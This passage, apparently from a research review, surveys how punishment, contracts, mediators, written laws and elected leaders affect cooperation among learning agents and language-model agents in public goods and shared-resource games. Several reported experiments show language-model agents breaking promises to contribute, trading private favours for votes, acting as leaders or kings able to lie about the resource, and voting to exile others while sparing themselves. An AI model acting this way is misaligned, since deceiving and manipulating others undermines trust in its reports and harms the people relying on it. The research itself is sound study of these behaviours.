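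Whether the players could chat was by far the best predictor of how well punishment worked. Longer games made punishment more effective only when players could chat. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that talking lets a group agree on expectations and coordinate fines. The number of coins removed by each coin spent on punishment had almost no predictive value, although the researchers acknowledge that their statistical model may have missed its effect.

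Errors in observing contributions can eliminate the benefit of punishment. Ambrus and Greiner (2011) ran long games in which players sometimes saw an incorrect record of a contribution. In these games, ordinary fines lowered net earnings even in the long run. Very severe fines raised cooperation enough to cover their cost, but players earned no more than they did without punishment. When everyone saw the true contributions, more severe fines raised both contributions and earnings. Agents that share a task but can't see each other's effort are closer to the games with errors.

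### Three ways to pay for punishment

One answer to second-order free-riding is to punish it too. In the standard example, a contributor that refuses to pay for a fine saves about 4 tokens, so a further fine of just over 4 deters the refusal and costs about 1.3 to impose. Somebody may refuse to pay that 1.3, but deterring them costs only about 0.4. The saving from refusing falls by two-thirds at each level but never reaches zero. In a related argument about evolution, Henrich and Boyd said that groups need each further level of punishment less often, so even a weak tendency to copy the majority can sustain punishment.

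A group that expects to keep meeting does not need further fines to punish members who refuse to pay for imposing the first ones. It can name in advance the member who must pay to impose any fine, and everyone can stop contributing for good if that member refuses. Refusing saves the member about 4 now but loses 12 in every later round, so the member pays if the probability of another round is above about 0.25. Grim trigger, in which everyone stops contributing for good after a single member free-rides, needs a probability of 0.5. Under the fining arrangement, the group fines the free-rider and continues to cooperate. This works only if all the members can see whether the named member paid and do not know which round is last.

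Members can also pay in advance into a fund that imposes the fines, which is known as pool punishment. If each of the four agents pays in slightly more than 1 token, the fund can deter one free-rider. These payments reveal second-order free-riders before anyone withholds a contribution, whereas under peer punishment, an agent that would never pay for a fine looks like any other contributor as long as everybody contributes. But with a fund, the group pays for enforcement even when there is nobody to punish, so each agent earns about 31 tokens instead of 32. An agent that skips the payment earns more than the rest unless the fund fines it too. Experiments with people suggest that pool punishment emerges only when the fund also fines those who don't pay into it, while peer punishment is more stable than theory predicts.

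Unlike fines, rewards don't destroy tokens, but they make second-order free-riding worse. If each token given is worth one token to the recipient, a contributor needs 12 tokens in rewards to do as well as it would by withholding. If all four agents contribute and reward each other, each gives 12, receives 12 and ends up with 32. An agent that contributes and accepts rewards but sends none ends up with 44, the same as the original free-rider. Agents also have to pay rewards in every round, whereas they pay for a fine only when somebody withholds. Alsobay and colleagues found that punishment worked better when people could also reward each other. This supports adding rewards to fines, but is little evidence about replacing fines with rewards.

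### Fines among learning agents

Agents in Clean Up can fine each other with a beam that takes 1 point from the agent firing it and 50 from an agent it hits. This 1:50 ratio favors the punisher far more than the 1:3 ratio in the human experiments. Even so, Jaques and colleagues observe that ordinary learning agents struggle to cooperate in this world. *Should I tear down this wall?* (2020), which used Clean Up for another purpose, got around this problem by giving some agents an extra reward for cleaning.

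Two problems hinder punishment more than the reward an agent gives up to fire the beam. First, as with a gift, the agent loses reward at once but benefits only after the target has learned to behave differently, and ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't connect the loss to the later benefit. Second, agents fire more or less at random early in training. They hit cleaners as well as free-riders, so agents don't learn to clean from the fines.

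Aiming the fining beam also takes effort. The map is 18 by 25 squares, but an agent sees only a 15-by-15 window and the beam has a limited range, so a cleaner at the river may have to stop work to find and fine a free-rider in the orchard.

In 2022, Vinitsky and colleagues addressed these problems by making every fine public. Each agent had a classifier that learned from everyone's fines which behaviour the group disapproved of, and a built-in motive to punish in line with the group. This motive rewards the punisher immediately, as anger may do in people. But the classifier learns whatever the group punishes, so agents could end up enforcing a useless or harmful rule. *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists public sanctioning among several additions, including reputation and inequity aversion, that enable agents in Clean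 Up to learn to punish free-riders.

A more recent design, *LMFPPO-UBP* (2026), punishes defectors without reducing contributors' rewards. The system deducts reward from each defector in proportion to its neighbours' contributions. No agent has to volunteer to punish, so second-order free-riding cannot arise, but the design needs an operator with the power to make these deductions.

### Will language models write punishment into their rules?

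*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared rules that agents wrote for themselves with rules that came from an automated search. Six copies of GPT-OSS-120B received 10 tokens per round, with a multiplier of 1.5, and could spend up to 3 tokens to fine another player. Each token spent took 3 from the target. Every ten rounds, an overseer removed the poorest player. In some runs, the agents could propose rules and vote on them. In others, they had to follow rules that the automated search had evolved in advance by testing many candidates in simulation.

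The evolved rules required each agent to contribute all 10 tokens and to spend 1 token fining anyone who contributed less. When all six agents are playing, one that withholds its 10 tokens gains 7.5, and each fine takes away 3, so three punishers are enough to deter it. Every agent has the same duty to punish, so one that leaves the fining to others breaks the rule. Groups using the evolved rules reached 0.47 on a score that combines productivity, survival and harm, compared with 0.38 for groups that wrote their own rules.

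In 30 runs across three environments, the self-governing agents never proposed that members pay to punish each other, though only ten of those runs used the public goods game. The agents did propose other penalties, such as a 5% charge for low contributions, but no way to enforce them. Niranjani and colleagues attribute this omission to a group's reluctance to sanction its own members.

When the researchers cut the multiplier to 0.75, contributing destroyed value, but the evolved rules still required agents to contribute and to fine anyone who didn't. Groups under these rules scored 0.48, while agents that wrote their own rules scored 0.54. A punishment rule keeps enforcing the behavior it was designed for, so someone has to update it when the incentives change.

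### An appointed enforcer

If a group appoints one enforcer, that enforcer can't leave the punishing to others. In the standard example, imposing a fine costs the enforcer 4 and brings it 8 if the fine restores one round of contributions, so even a self-interested enforcer may be willing to pay. In a large group, the enforcer would need a salary funded by the members, and it could take the salary without fining anyone.

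*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement with six language models. In each of 20 rounds, five agents receive 20 tokens each and choose how much to contribute to a pool, which is multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. One agent is the manager, and only it sees who contributed what. Each round it can spend up to 10 tokens of its own payoff on fines and another 10 on rewards, and each token spent takes three from another agent or gives it three. An agent that withholds all 20 tokens gains 13.6, so the manager's maximum of 30 tokens in fines can deter two full free-riders but not three.

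Most of the improvement that the researchers attribute to a manager seems to come from letting the agents talk. Grok 3 cooperated 16% of the time in groups with no manager and no communication, 95% in groups that could talk but had no manager, and 100% in groups with both. For Qwen Plus, the rates were 0%, 62%, and between 56% and 76%. These rates count any contribution above zero as cooperation, and Qwen's 62% corresponds to an average contribution of less than 6 tokens.

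Groups that mixed five models give a fairer comparison, because they could talk with or without a manager. With an elected manager, they cooperated 99–100% of the time. Without one, the mix that excluded Qwen still cooperated 99.5% of the time, but the five mixes that included it cooperated only 80.5–90% of the time. A manager therefore seems to help when a group contains a persistent free-rider, although each mix without a manager had only two runs.

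Managers may not need to use fines or rewards often. In another set of runs, a manager from one model family supervised four workers from another. Qwen workers cooperated 91–95% of the time under Claude, Grok or GPT-4o, and the results show no fines or rewards with any of these managers. Either the threat of fines was enough to keep the workers cooperating, or talking was again enough.

Elections, held every five rounds, rarely removed a manager. Single-model groups never replaced a manager in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in 4 of 48. The opposition usually split its votes among several challengers. Paying the manager 5 tokens per round also encouraged agents to offer each other private favours for votes. Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok made such offers only when the manager was paid, while GPT-4o never made any. Agents kept only 18% of the deals the researchers could trace.

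Seyedin and colleagues also varied who could see the punishments. When everyone saw each fine and the reason for it, Claude, GPT-4o and Grok never contributed substantially less than they had promised. When even the target didn't learn who had fined it, Claude fell substantially short in 2.0% of cases, GPT-4o in 2.4% and Grok in 4.3%. These increases are small and come from few runs, and a target could guess who had fined it, since only the manager could impose fines. Publishing the fines may still help agents that usually keep their promises, but it didn't help with Qwen, which broke about 21% of its promises either way.

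## Can contracts and mediators bind agents to contribute?

Agents that can talk can promise to contribute, but they may not keep the promise. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) calls this a commitment problem, which better information cannot solve. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players already know all the payoffs, and each gains by defecting whatever the other says. But if one player could commit to cooperating only if the other does, the other's best choice would be to cooperate.

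Agents can commit to contributing through a contract or a mediator. Under a contract, they still choose their own actions but must pay each other amounts that depend on those actions. A mediator is a third party that follows a published plan when acting for the agents who delegate to it.

### How a contract changes the game

The payments in a contract add up to zero, so it moves value between agents without creating or destroying any. Suppose the four agents in the standard example agree that anyone who withholds a token will pay the others a fixed amount, split equally. Withholding a token gains an agent 0.6, so contributing becomes the better choice when the payment is more than 0.6. At 0.75, an agent that withholds all 20 tokens pays 15, and each of the others receives 5 of it:

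| Others who contribute all 20 tokens | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from contributing 20 | 23 | 26 | 29 | 32 |
| Payoff from withholding | 20 | 23 | 26 | 29 |

The contract makes contributing the dominant strategy. When everyone contributes, nobody pays, so the contract's only cost to the group is enforcement. If an agent doesn't contribute, the others gain by collecting its payment, whereas an agent that imposes a fine has to pay to do so.

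### When contracts guarantee the best outcome

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Get It in Writing* that contracts can lead self-interested agents to the highest total reward in any simulated world whose full state they can see. One agent proposes a contract before play begins, and it takes effect only if every agent accepts. The proposer must be able to choose from a rich set of contracts, with payments that depend on the state and everyone's actions and can be as large as the most an agent could earn in the whole game. The agents cannot break the contract, because it changes their rewards directly. Under these conditions, every subgame perfect equilibrium maximises the total reward, whereas the folk theorem shows only that good equilibria exist alongside bad ones.

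The standard example illustrates the proof. If the agents reject the contract, they all withhold and get 20 each, so the other three will refuse any contract that leaves them with less. The group can produce at most 128, so the proposer can keep at most 128 − 3 × 20 = 68. It gets this amount by proposing a contract that penalizes withholding enough to deter it and charges each of the others 12 for signing. Any contract that led to less than full contribution would leave the proposer with less than 68.

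At a charge of 12, the other three get 20 whether they accept or refuse, so they might refuse. The proposer could then get them to accept by charging slightly less, but a smaller discount would always earn it more, leaving it with no best offer. An equilibrium requires a best offer, so in equilibrium the others must accept the charge of 12.

The contract ends free-riding but gives the whole gain of 48 to the proposer. Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge that this can be unfair, and that limiting the payments to make it fairer may reduce the total reward. Letting several agents propose contracts doesn't reliably solve the problem either, because an agent may use its turn to improve what it would get by rejecting the next proposal, even if this lowers the total reward.

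The proof also assumes that agents accept a contract that would benefit them. If they all vote at once, an agent that expects another to refuse loses nothing by refusing too. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that in their version of contracting, it remains an equilibrium for every agent to refuse and then defect. Voting in turn would help, because the last voter would know that its vote was decisive if everyone else had accepted.

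### Contracts among learning agents

Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts with groups of two, four and eight learning agents. They fixed the form of the contract in each game and let the agents choose only the size of the payment. In Clean Up, an agent earned up to 0.2 for each piece of waste it removed, and the others shared the cost. In Harvest, an agent that picked an apple with fewer than four others nearby paid up to 10 to the rest of the agents. In a traffic game, an ambulance could pay the cars ahead to let it pass. The ambulance lost 100 for every step of delay, while the cars lost only 1 per step.

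Groups with contracts usually earned more than groups whose agents trained separately or could only give each other gifts. But ordinary training worked poorly in Clean Up with four or eight agents, probably because the agents had to judge contracts before learning how to play under them. The researchers therefore trained agents under randomly chosen contracts before letting them propose and accept contracts. With this method, agents in Clean Up and Harvest did at least as well as a single controller trained to run the whole group, except in Harvest with two agents. The Harvest map was large enough for two agents to stay out of each other's way, so there was little free-riding to prevent.

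The researchers wrote the contracts' terms by hand, which made the agents' task easier. An agent in Clean Up had to learn how much to pay for cleaning, but it didn't have to learn that cleaning was the behaviour worth paying for.

### How a mediator works

A mediator can achieve the same result without payments. In the standard example, its plan might be to contribute everyone's tokens if all four agents delegate to it, and otherwise to withhold the tokens of the agents that did.

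Suppose three agents have delegated. If the fourth delegates too, it gets 32. If it stays out, the mediator withholds the other three agents' tokens, and the fourth gets 20 by withholding or 8 by contributing. It is therefore an equilibrium for all four to delegate. Delegating is also safe, because if anyone else stays out, an agent that delegates gets what it would have got by withholding. But an agent therefore has no reason to delegate if it expects another to stay out, so it is also an equilibrium for nobody to delegate.

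Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a mediator together with agents that could delegate their actions to it. In a prisoner's dilemma, two agents without a mediator cooperated less than 1% of the time. When a mediator was available, each agent delegated to it about 96% of the time. The mediator learned to cooperate 98% of the time when both agents delegated, but only 1% of the time when just one did.

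Punishing agents that don't delegate to a mediator can discourage delegation. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) compared two mediators in Clean Up. Each mediator played a cooperative strategy if both agents delegated. If only one did, the first mediator left play unchanged, while the second punished the agent that had not delegated. Agents learned to always delegate to the first mediator and never to the second. Early in training, an agent that delegated to the second mediator usually did so alone, and the punishment then reduced both agents' rewards.

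### The participation problem

The agreements discussed so far take effect only if every agent accepts. If a contract binds only those who sign, an agent may do better by staying out, as with the exchange of rewards. When three of the four agents sign, they get 24 each and the outsider gets 44. None of the three would gain by leaving, because the remaining two would get only 16 each if they kept contributing, less than the 20 they would get without a contract. They would therefore end the contract, and the agent that left would get 20 instead of 24. In equilibrium, three agents sign and one free-rides.

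Signing leaves agents better off only if more than N/r agents contribute. With r fixed at 1.6, a group of 100 needs 63 signers, and the other 37 can free-ride. If the return per token stays at 0.4 instead, three signers are enough however large the group is, so 97 of 100 can free-ride. Every agent would rather be an outsider than a signer, so they may all wait for others to sign first.

In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) found in theory that players can form sanctioning institutions that govern only some of them. People in their experiment did form institutions, and these institutions raised cooperation and the group's welfare.

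Requiring every agent to sign removes the advantage of staying out, as it does for reward exchanges, but it also lets any agent block the contract, whether out of self-interest or because of a fault. If each agent has an independent 99% chance of signing, the contract takes effect 96% of the time in a group of four but only 37% of the time in a group of 100.

An agent can also demand payment for signing. The other three gain 12 each from the contract, so the agent could ask for up to 36, the amount the proposer collects in the proof by Christoffersen and colleagues. If two agents each demand 36, the total gain of 48 cannot cover both.

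Requiring unanimity also works only if the willing agents don't make a separate deal after one refuses. If three agents sign a new contract, they get 24 each, instead of 20 with no contract. A fourth agent that expects them to do this will refuse the original contract and get 44 by free-riding.

A group could lower the threshold to, say, 90 signatures out of 100. The contract would then take effect even if ten agents refused to sign, but those ten could free-ride. With r at 1.6, if exactly 90 agents signed, each signer would get 28.8 instead of 32, while each outsider would get 48.8.

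### Contributing less when someone stays out

A mediator can reduce the advantage of staying out without ending cooperation altogether. Ivanov and colleagues studied a public goods game in which three agents each have one token and the multiplier is 2. They first trained a mediator only to maximise the total reward of the agents that delegated to it. When two agents delegated, the mediator contributed for both. The third agent then had no reason to delegate, because it got 4/3 by staying out and would have got 1 by joining.

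The mediator was then trained under two added constraints: agents should do at least as well by delegating as by staying out, and outsiders should not do better than they would by joining. In the three-agent game, the mediator's best plan under these constraints is to contribute with 75% probability when only two agents delegate. This lowers the outsider's expected payoff to 1, so it no longer gains by staying out. The trained mediator contributed 77% of the time in this situation.

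| Number of agents | Delegated to the simple mediator | Delegated to the constrained mediator | Reward with the simple mediator | Reward with the constrained mediator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66% | 92% | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 16% | 96% | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 25 | 12% | 93% | 0.01 | 0.82 |

The reward scale runs from 0 to 1. In the two larger groups, the simple mediator almost never contributed, so free-riding on the agents that delegated was not the only problem.

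Longer commitments also raised rewards. In a version of the game with many steps, three agents using the constrained mediator reached a reward of 0.48 when they could leave after every step, and 0.99 when each decision lasted ten steps. With the simple mediator, the reward rose from 0.15 to 0.96. Under ten-step decisions, delegating has to be worthwhile only on average over the ten steps, rather than at every step.

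In the standard example, if one agent stayed out, a mediator could contribute for the other three with a probability of just under 50%. The outsider would then expect slightly less than the 32 it would get by joining. If it stayed out anyway, the other three would still expect almost 22 each, compared with 20 under a strict unanimity rule. But they would prefer the mediator to contribute every time and give them 24, so the plan works only if they can't change it after the refusal.

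### Why one-sided promises can fail

Agents might try to avoid the need for consent by making binding promises on their own. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000; final version published 2005) analyses players who can each promise to pay others depending on what everyone does. Even though courts or other third parties enforce the promises and negotiating costs nothing, the players may fail to reach the best outcome.

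In one example, two players each get 2 if both contribute and 0 if neither does. If only one contributes, that player gets −1 and the other gets 4. A player gains 2 by not contributing when the other does, so it seems enough for each to promise the other 2 for contributing, which would make both willing to contribute.

But the first player can do better by instead promising the second slightly more than 1 for each contribution that either player makes. This just covers the second player's loss from contributing alone and makes contributing more expensive for the first player. The second player now contributes while the first withholds and gets almost 3, more than the 2 it would get if both contributed. The second player could use the same tactic. Each player can secure about 3 if it is the only one making promises, but the two can produce at most 4 together, so no pair of promises leads both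 to contribute in equilibrium.

This failure depends on the payoffs. Jackson and Wilkie also describe a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while its partner gets 0. Each player can again secure 3 through its own promises, but here promises can sustain mutual cooperation because it already gives each player 3.

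The failure doesn't occur in the standard example either, because it has more than two players. An agent can commit to contributing by promising each of the others a large sum if it withholds. With two players, the other can cancel this commitment by promising to return the money. With three or more, a player trying to cancel it would have to return everyone's share while receiving only its own. One-sided promises can therefore support full contribution among four agents, although everyone withholding remains an equilibrium.

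Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, showed how two players can avoid the problem too. The players make small promises over many rounds, with a limit on how much each can add per round. They continue to another round only if both agree. Otherwise, they play the game with the promises made so far.

Suppose the four agents in the standard example must each contribute everything or nothing, and can add promises worth at most 1 token per round. In every round, each agent promises to give up 1 more token if it is the only one that withholds. After 13 rounds, a lone free-rider would get 31 instead of 44, so contributing is better when the others contribute. If an agent makes a different promise, the others stop the process and everyone withholds. One round of promises is too small to make contributing alone worthwhile, so the threat to withhold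 remains credible.

Geffner and colleagues proved that this procedure can achieve any division of the highest possible total, as long as each player gets more than in the equilibrium they started from. The starting equilibrium must be non-degenerate, so that small changes in the payoffs cannot eliminate it. In one game that violates this condition, two players start with 5 each, but one can use a tiny promise to secure at least 9 and leave the other with 2. Geffner and colleagues proved that the good outcome is an equilibrium, but not that players will find it. They suggest agreeing on a default division, such as equal shares of the gain.

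### What enforcement requires

The agents in these models cannot break their contracts, but deployed agents might. In CoopEval, language models proposed contracts and mediators, voted on them and decided whether to accept the winning proposal. The benchmark then carried out the terms. Outside a benchmark, someone has to establish what each agent did and enforce the terms.

Contributions must be verifiable. Suppose the record detects a withheld token with probability d and wrongly reports a contributed token as withheld with probability f. In the standard example, contributing is worthwhile for an agent concerned only with its average payoff if

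payment per token × (d − f) > 0.6

If the record correctly reports half of the withheld tokens and makes no false reports, the payment must exceed 1.2. If it also reports 10% of contributed tokens as withheld, the payment must exceed 1.5. If it reports contributed and withheld tokens as withheld at the same rate, no payment is large enough, because the record contains no information about what the agent did.

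Christoffersen and colleagues show that a contract can work without observing actions directly if changes in the state of the world reveal which agent broke the agreement. But a contract that depends only on a team's total output has the problem Holmström identified. Its payments add up to zero, so it cannot punish everyone at once. Contracts are therefore better suited to counted tokens or logged requests than to hidden effort.

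The agents also need something of value to transfer. Tewolde and colleagues point out that such transfers are often impossible, for example when an item is worth much more to its owner than to anyone else. A learning agent's reward can serve as currency during training, but a deployed agent may no longer receive a reward. The agents must then transfer something relevant to their instructions or valued by their operators, such as money or a computing budget.

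Finally, somebody must be able to collect the payment. By the time it is due, an agent may have spent its money, or its operator may have abandoned its identity. A deposit paid in advance avoids both problems. Under the contract at 0.75 per token, each agent could deposit the equivalent of 15 tokens with a third party and get it back after contributing everything. Jackson and Wilkie show that adding a third party with no stake in the game can make cooperation possible even in the two-player example where one-sided promises fail.

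A mediator needs control over whatever the agents are supposed to contribute, though it doesn't need to collect payments. Agents can easily hand over tokens, but if the contribution is careful work, the mediator must be able to direct the agent or do the work itself. It must also prevent the agent from acting separately after delegating.

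## Can agents govern a shared resource so that it lasts?

Contracts and mediators need an enforcer, but Ostrom found communities that made and enforced their own rules for shared fisheries or pastures. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), which gives language-model agents a similar test. Other researchers have since added laws, elections and unequal power to similar games.

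### How a shared stock collapses

In GovSim's fishery, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 units of fish. Each round, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The catches then become public, the agents talk, and the remaining fish double, up to 100. The game lasts 12 rounds, but it ends early if the stock falls below 5, because the fish then collapse for good. Two other scenarios use the same arithmetic for sheep on a pasture and factories that pollute a river.

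Five agents sharing a stock of 100 units can each take 10 every round indefinitely, because the 50 units they leave grow back to 100. If one agent takes 30 while the others take 10 each, the remaining 30 units grow to 60, and the amount each agent can safely take falls to 6. If the same agent takes 30 again while the others take 6 each, only 6 units remain, which grow to 12 for the third round.

An agent also gains from a smaller excess. When the lake is full, if an agent catches one extra fish now, the group must catch 2 fewer in the next round to restore the stock. That agent's equal share of the cut is 0.4 fish, so its net gain is 0.6 fish.

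A lake's fish stock can last even if one agent free-rides. If that agent takes 30 in every round and the other four cut their catches to 5 each, the total is still 50 and the stock recovers fully. The stock can also collapse when nobody free-rides, for example if all five agents wrongly believe that 20 each is safe. Survival alone therefore doesn't show whether an institution has curbed free-riding or corrected a poor forecast of the stock.

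### Greed or miscalculation?

Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models in 2024, with five runs per scenario. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for all 12 rounds in 53% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 47% and GPT-4-turbo at 40%. Most models never sustained it that long. Runs with Llama-3-70B ended after one round, in which agents took an average of 20 units each, a fifth of the stock, and their shares were nearly equal. This looks more like a shared mistake than one agent exploiting the rest, although an agent that expects the others to exhaust the resource also has a reason to take what it can.

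Other results point to poor forecasting. In a test outside the group, even the best model chose a sustainable catch only about 30% of the time. Scores on this test explained 92% of the variation in survival time between models, though stronger models may be better at both tasks. The researchers also added a sentence to the agents' memories saying that the stock would shrink if every agent caught more than a given amount. Survival rose by four rounds on average, with no change in payoffs or penalties. But the sentence gave every agent the same number, so it may have worked as an informal quota as well as a forecast.

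Groups running the four most successful models overused the resource by 22% more when agents could not talk to each other. In their discussions, agents mostly negotiated or shared information, and only about 1% of their statements were excuses or threats of punishment.

To test the effect of a deliberate free-rider, the researchers had four GPT-4o agents play three rounds, then added a fifth told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. Survival fell from 53% to 33%, and the average total catch per agent from 66 to 35. In one successful run, the established agents persuaded the newcomer to take less. The replication *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* largely reproduced the original findings about model size.

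More recent evidence also suggests that how agents reason can matter even when their incentives stay the same. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) ran GovSim with five copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B that could not communicate. When each agent reasoned about the situation before acting, the resource lasted for 27% of the 12 rounds on average. Asking agents to predict each other's moves raised this only to 32%, because an agent that expected the others to harvest had a reason to harvest first. When the prompt asked agents to work out whether they were competing for the same resource and how to divide it, the resource lasted for 85% of the rounds. Without the first question, the figure fell to 58%, as agents tended to divide the whole stock instead of the amount that would grow back. All five agents followed the same prompt, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would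 still work if one agent ignored it.

An experiment with a shared energy reserve does more to separate the two explanations. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), by Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, four agents had surplus electricity by day and needed power at night. Each could store energy, reduce its own use, or add to or draw from the reserve. The agents could not talk to each other or see who had taken what. The reserve regrew fastest when half full.

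Each group needed 11 kWh from the reserve per round. When peak regrowth was at least 11 kWh, groups running GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3 preserved the reserve almost perfectly. When peak regrowth was only 9.2 kWh, groups effectively emptied the reserve within 24 rounds in 29 of 30 runs.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues then calculated what self-interested agents would do if each followed a fixed strategy. With a discount factor of 0.95 on later rounds, the agents would preserve the reserve even under scarcity. At 0.90, they would drain it about as badly as the models did. Self-interest alone therefore doesn't explain the depletion, because patient enough agents would have held back. The researchers could not tell whether the models planned poorly, misunderstood regrowth or failed to coordinate. More reasoning effort greatly reduced the shortfall for Gemini but not for GPT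 or Grok.

### Ostrom's conditions

Ostrom identified eight design principles in commons that had lasted for generations. Five of them bear directly on these simulations:

- **Boundaries:** it is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
- **Fitted rules:** limits match local conditions, such as a quota that follows the stock.
- **Monitoring:** the users, or people answerable to them, check the resource and how much each member takes.
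- **Graduated sanctions:** penalties start small and grow with the seriousness or repetition of an offence.
- **Users' say:** most people bound by the rules can take part in changing them.

The other three concern cheap ways to settle disputes, outside recognition of the users' right to organise, and layers of governance for large systems.

Monitoring and sanctions mainly address free-riding, although they cost effort and so invite second-order free-riding. A fitted quota can also correct poor forecasting, because members need only follow it and don't have to calculate the safe catch themselves. No simulation supplies all five conditions in full:

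| Simulation | Boundaries | Who sees individual use | Sanctions | Users' say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GovSim | Fixed group | Everyone, after each harvest | Criticism | Discussion |
| Laws written by agents | Members can exile one another | Laws can respond to each catch | Any penalty the agents enact | Proposals and votes |
| Elected leaders | Fixed group | The leader, who reports to the others | Criticism or loss of office | Elections and discussion |
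| A boss or king | Fixed group | The boss or king, before it acts | None | None |
| Energy reserve | Fixed group | Nobody | None | None |
| Shared computer | Fixed group | Everyone sees the bids | Loss of goodwill | Bargaining and ballots |

### Laws that agents write themselves

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), Rehm let five agents write laws for a GovSim fishery as short computer programs. Before the agents vote, software tests each proposal and previews its effects. A law that wins a majority runs in every later round. It can cap catches, impose fines, redistribute savings or expel a member. Each agent needs 7 fish per round, and one that runs out of both fish and savings leaves the game permanently.

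Rehm ran eight models five times in each condition. The table shows how often a group lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving:

| Condition | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance: a full lake yields 50 fish per round | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Duress: the yield falls to 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity: the yield falls to 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

Under abundance, survival was 22.5 percentage points higher with laws, but this could be due to chance after correcting for the six comparisons Rehm made (p = 0.21). Rehm's measure of overfishing hardly changed (20.8 without laws and 19.8 with them), so there is also little sign that the laws worked by stopping free-riders. Across the three conditions, 47% of proposals were catch limits and 30% were measures to support poorer members, so helping members who were short of fish may explain part of the gain.

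Under fatal scarcity, the lake's yield of 28 fish could feed four agents but not all five, even with perfect restraint. Agents often proposed exile, but across all three conditions they passed only 1.6% of the bills whose previews listed the members to be removed. Under fatal scarcity, 91 of 118 such bills would have removed two or more members at once, although removing one early could have been enough.

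Exile here was a way to ration the resource, and an agent could be exiled without having broken any rule. Every remaining agent would benefit and only the exiled one would lose, so each had a reason to want someone else to go. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for bills it had proposed 85% of the time when the preview named another agent for exile, but 3% of the time when it named Qwen itself. Self-protection doesn't fully explain why bills were rejected, though, because agents that a bill would have spared voted for it only 18% of the time.

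The timing of the removal also affected the vote. Rehm took one law from the simulation and changed when it would expel a member. The law won 8% of votes when the preview named a member who would be expelled immediately and 55% when the removal would happen later. Most voters who saw the delayed version mentioned the removal in their explanations, so they had not overlooked it.

Under fatal scarcity, survival rose to 27.5% when agents reasoned at greater length, and also when the group started with a treasury of 100 units. In the first case, all eleven successful groups reduced their membership. In the second, ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members by redistributing the savings. Letting one agent enact laws without a vote raised survival only to 15%, which could be due to chance. The main obstacle under fatal scarcity was deciding who would bear an unavoidable loss. Neither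 better forecasting nor an end to free-riding would have settled that.

### Elected leaders

A leader can announce a safe catch without the power to enforce it. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) adds elections to GovSim. In each of six cycles, four candidates propose plans for the resource and the other agents elect one of them. Every agent still decides its own catch. Only the leader sees the true catches, and it may misreport them. The stock grows by a random factor between 1 and 3.

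In 640 simulations with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, groups with elected leaders harvested 55% more in total than groups without leaders and survived more than twice as long. Part of this advantage may come from the candidates' personalities. The prompts made some candidates altruistic or prosocial and others individualistic or competitive, while groups without leaders contained only neutral agents. In a group of eight, four members were candidates.

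Personalities alone can't explain the results in larger groups. Without a leader, twenty GPT-4.1 agents emptied the resource in the first cycle of every run. With elected leaders, groups of the same size lasted 5.6 cycles on average. Even if all four candidates had taken nothing, the other sixteen agents could have emptied the resource, so having leaders must have caused ordinary members to take less.

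The elections kept most free-riders out of office but didn't stop them from free-riding. Competitive candidates often received no votes, yet in mixed groups of eight GPT-4o agents they took 11.5 units per cycle, compared with a safe share of about 6.25 when the stock was full. Altruistic and prosocial candidates took about 4.7. Leadership therefore seems to have helped the group settle on a sustainable total, with restrained members making up for those who took too much.

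Appointed leaders sometimes did better than elected ones. In groups of eight GPT-4o agents instructed to be truthful, 90% of groups with an appointed prosocial leader lasted all six cycles, compared with 63% of groups with elected leaders. No group survived under an appointed competitive leader. Elections are therefore most useful when nobody knows in advance which candidate would lead well.

### A member with more power

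*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tested what happens when one agent has more power than the others. It adapts a 2011 experiment by James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker. Four agents share a pool that starts at $120. After each of 12 rounds, the money left in the pool doubles, up to a maximum of $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. Each agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves in the pool.

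In the equal version, all four agents choose at once and may take up to $30. A boss has the same limit but chooses last, after seeing what the others took. A king also chooses last and may take everything that remains. In a fourth version, the king first announces the size of the pool and may lie about it. The table shows the share of five runs that lasted all 12 rounds:

| Model | Equal members | Boss | King | King who can lie |
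|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Groups of equals did well here partly because every agent earns something from the money left in the pool, which makes restraint easier than in GovSim.

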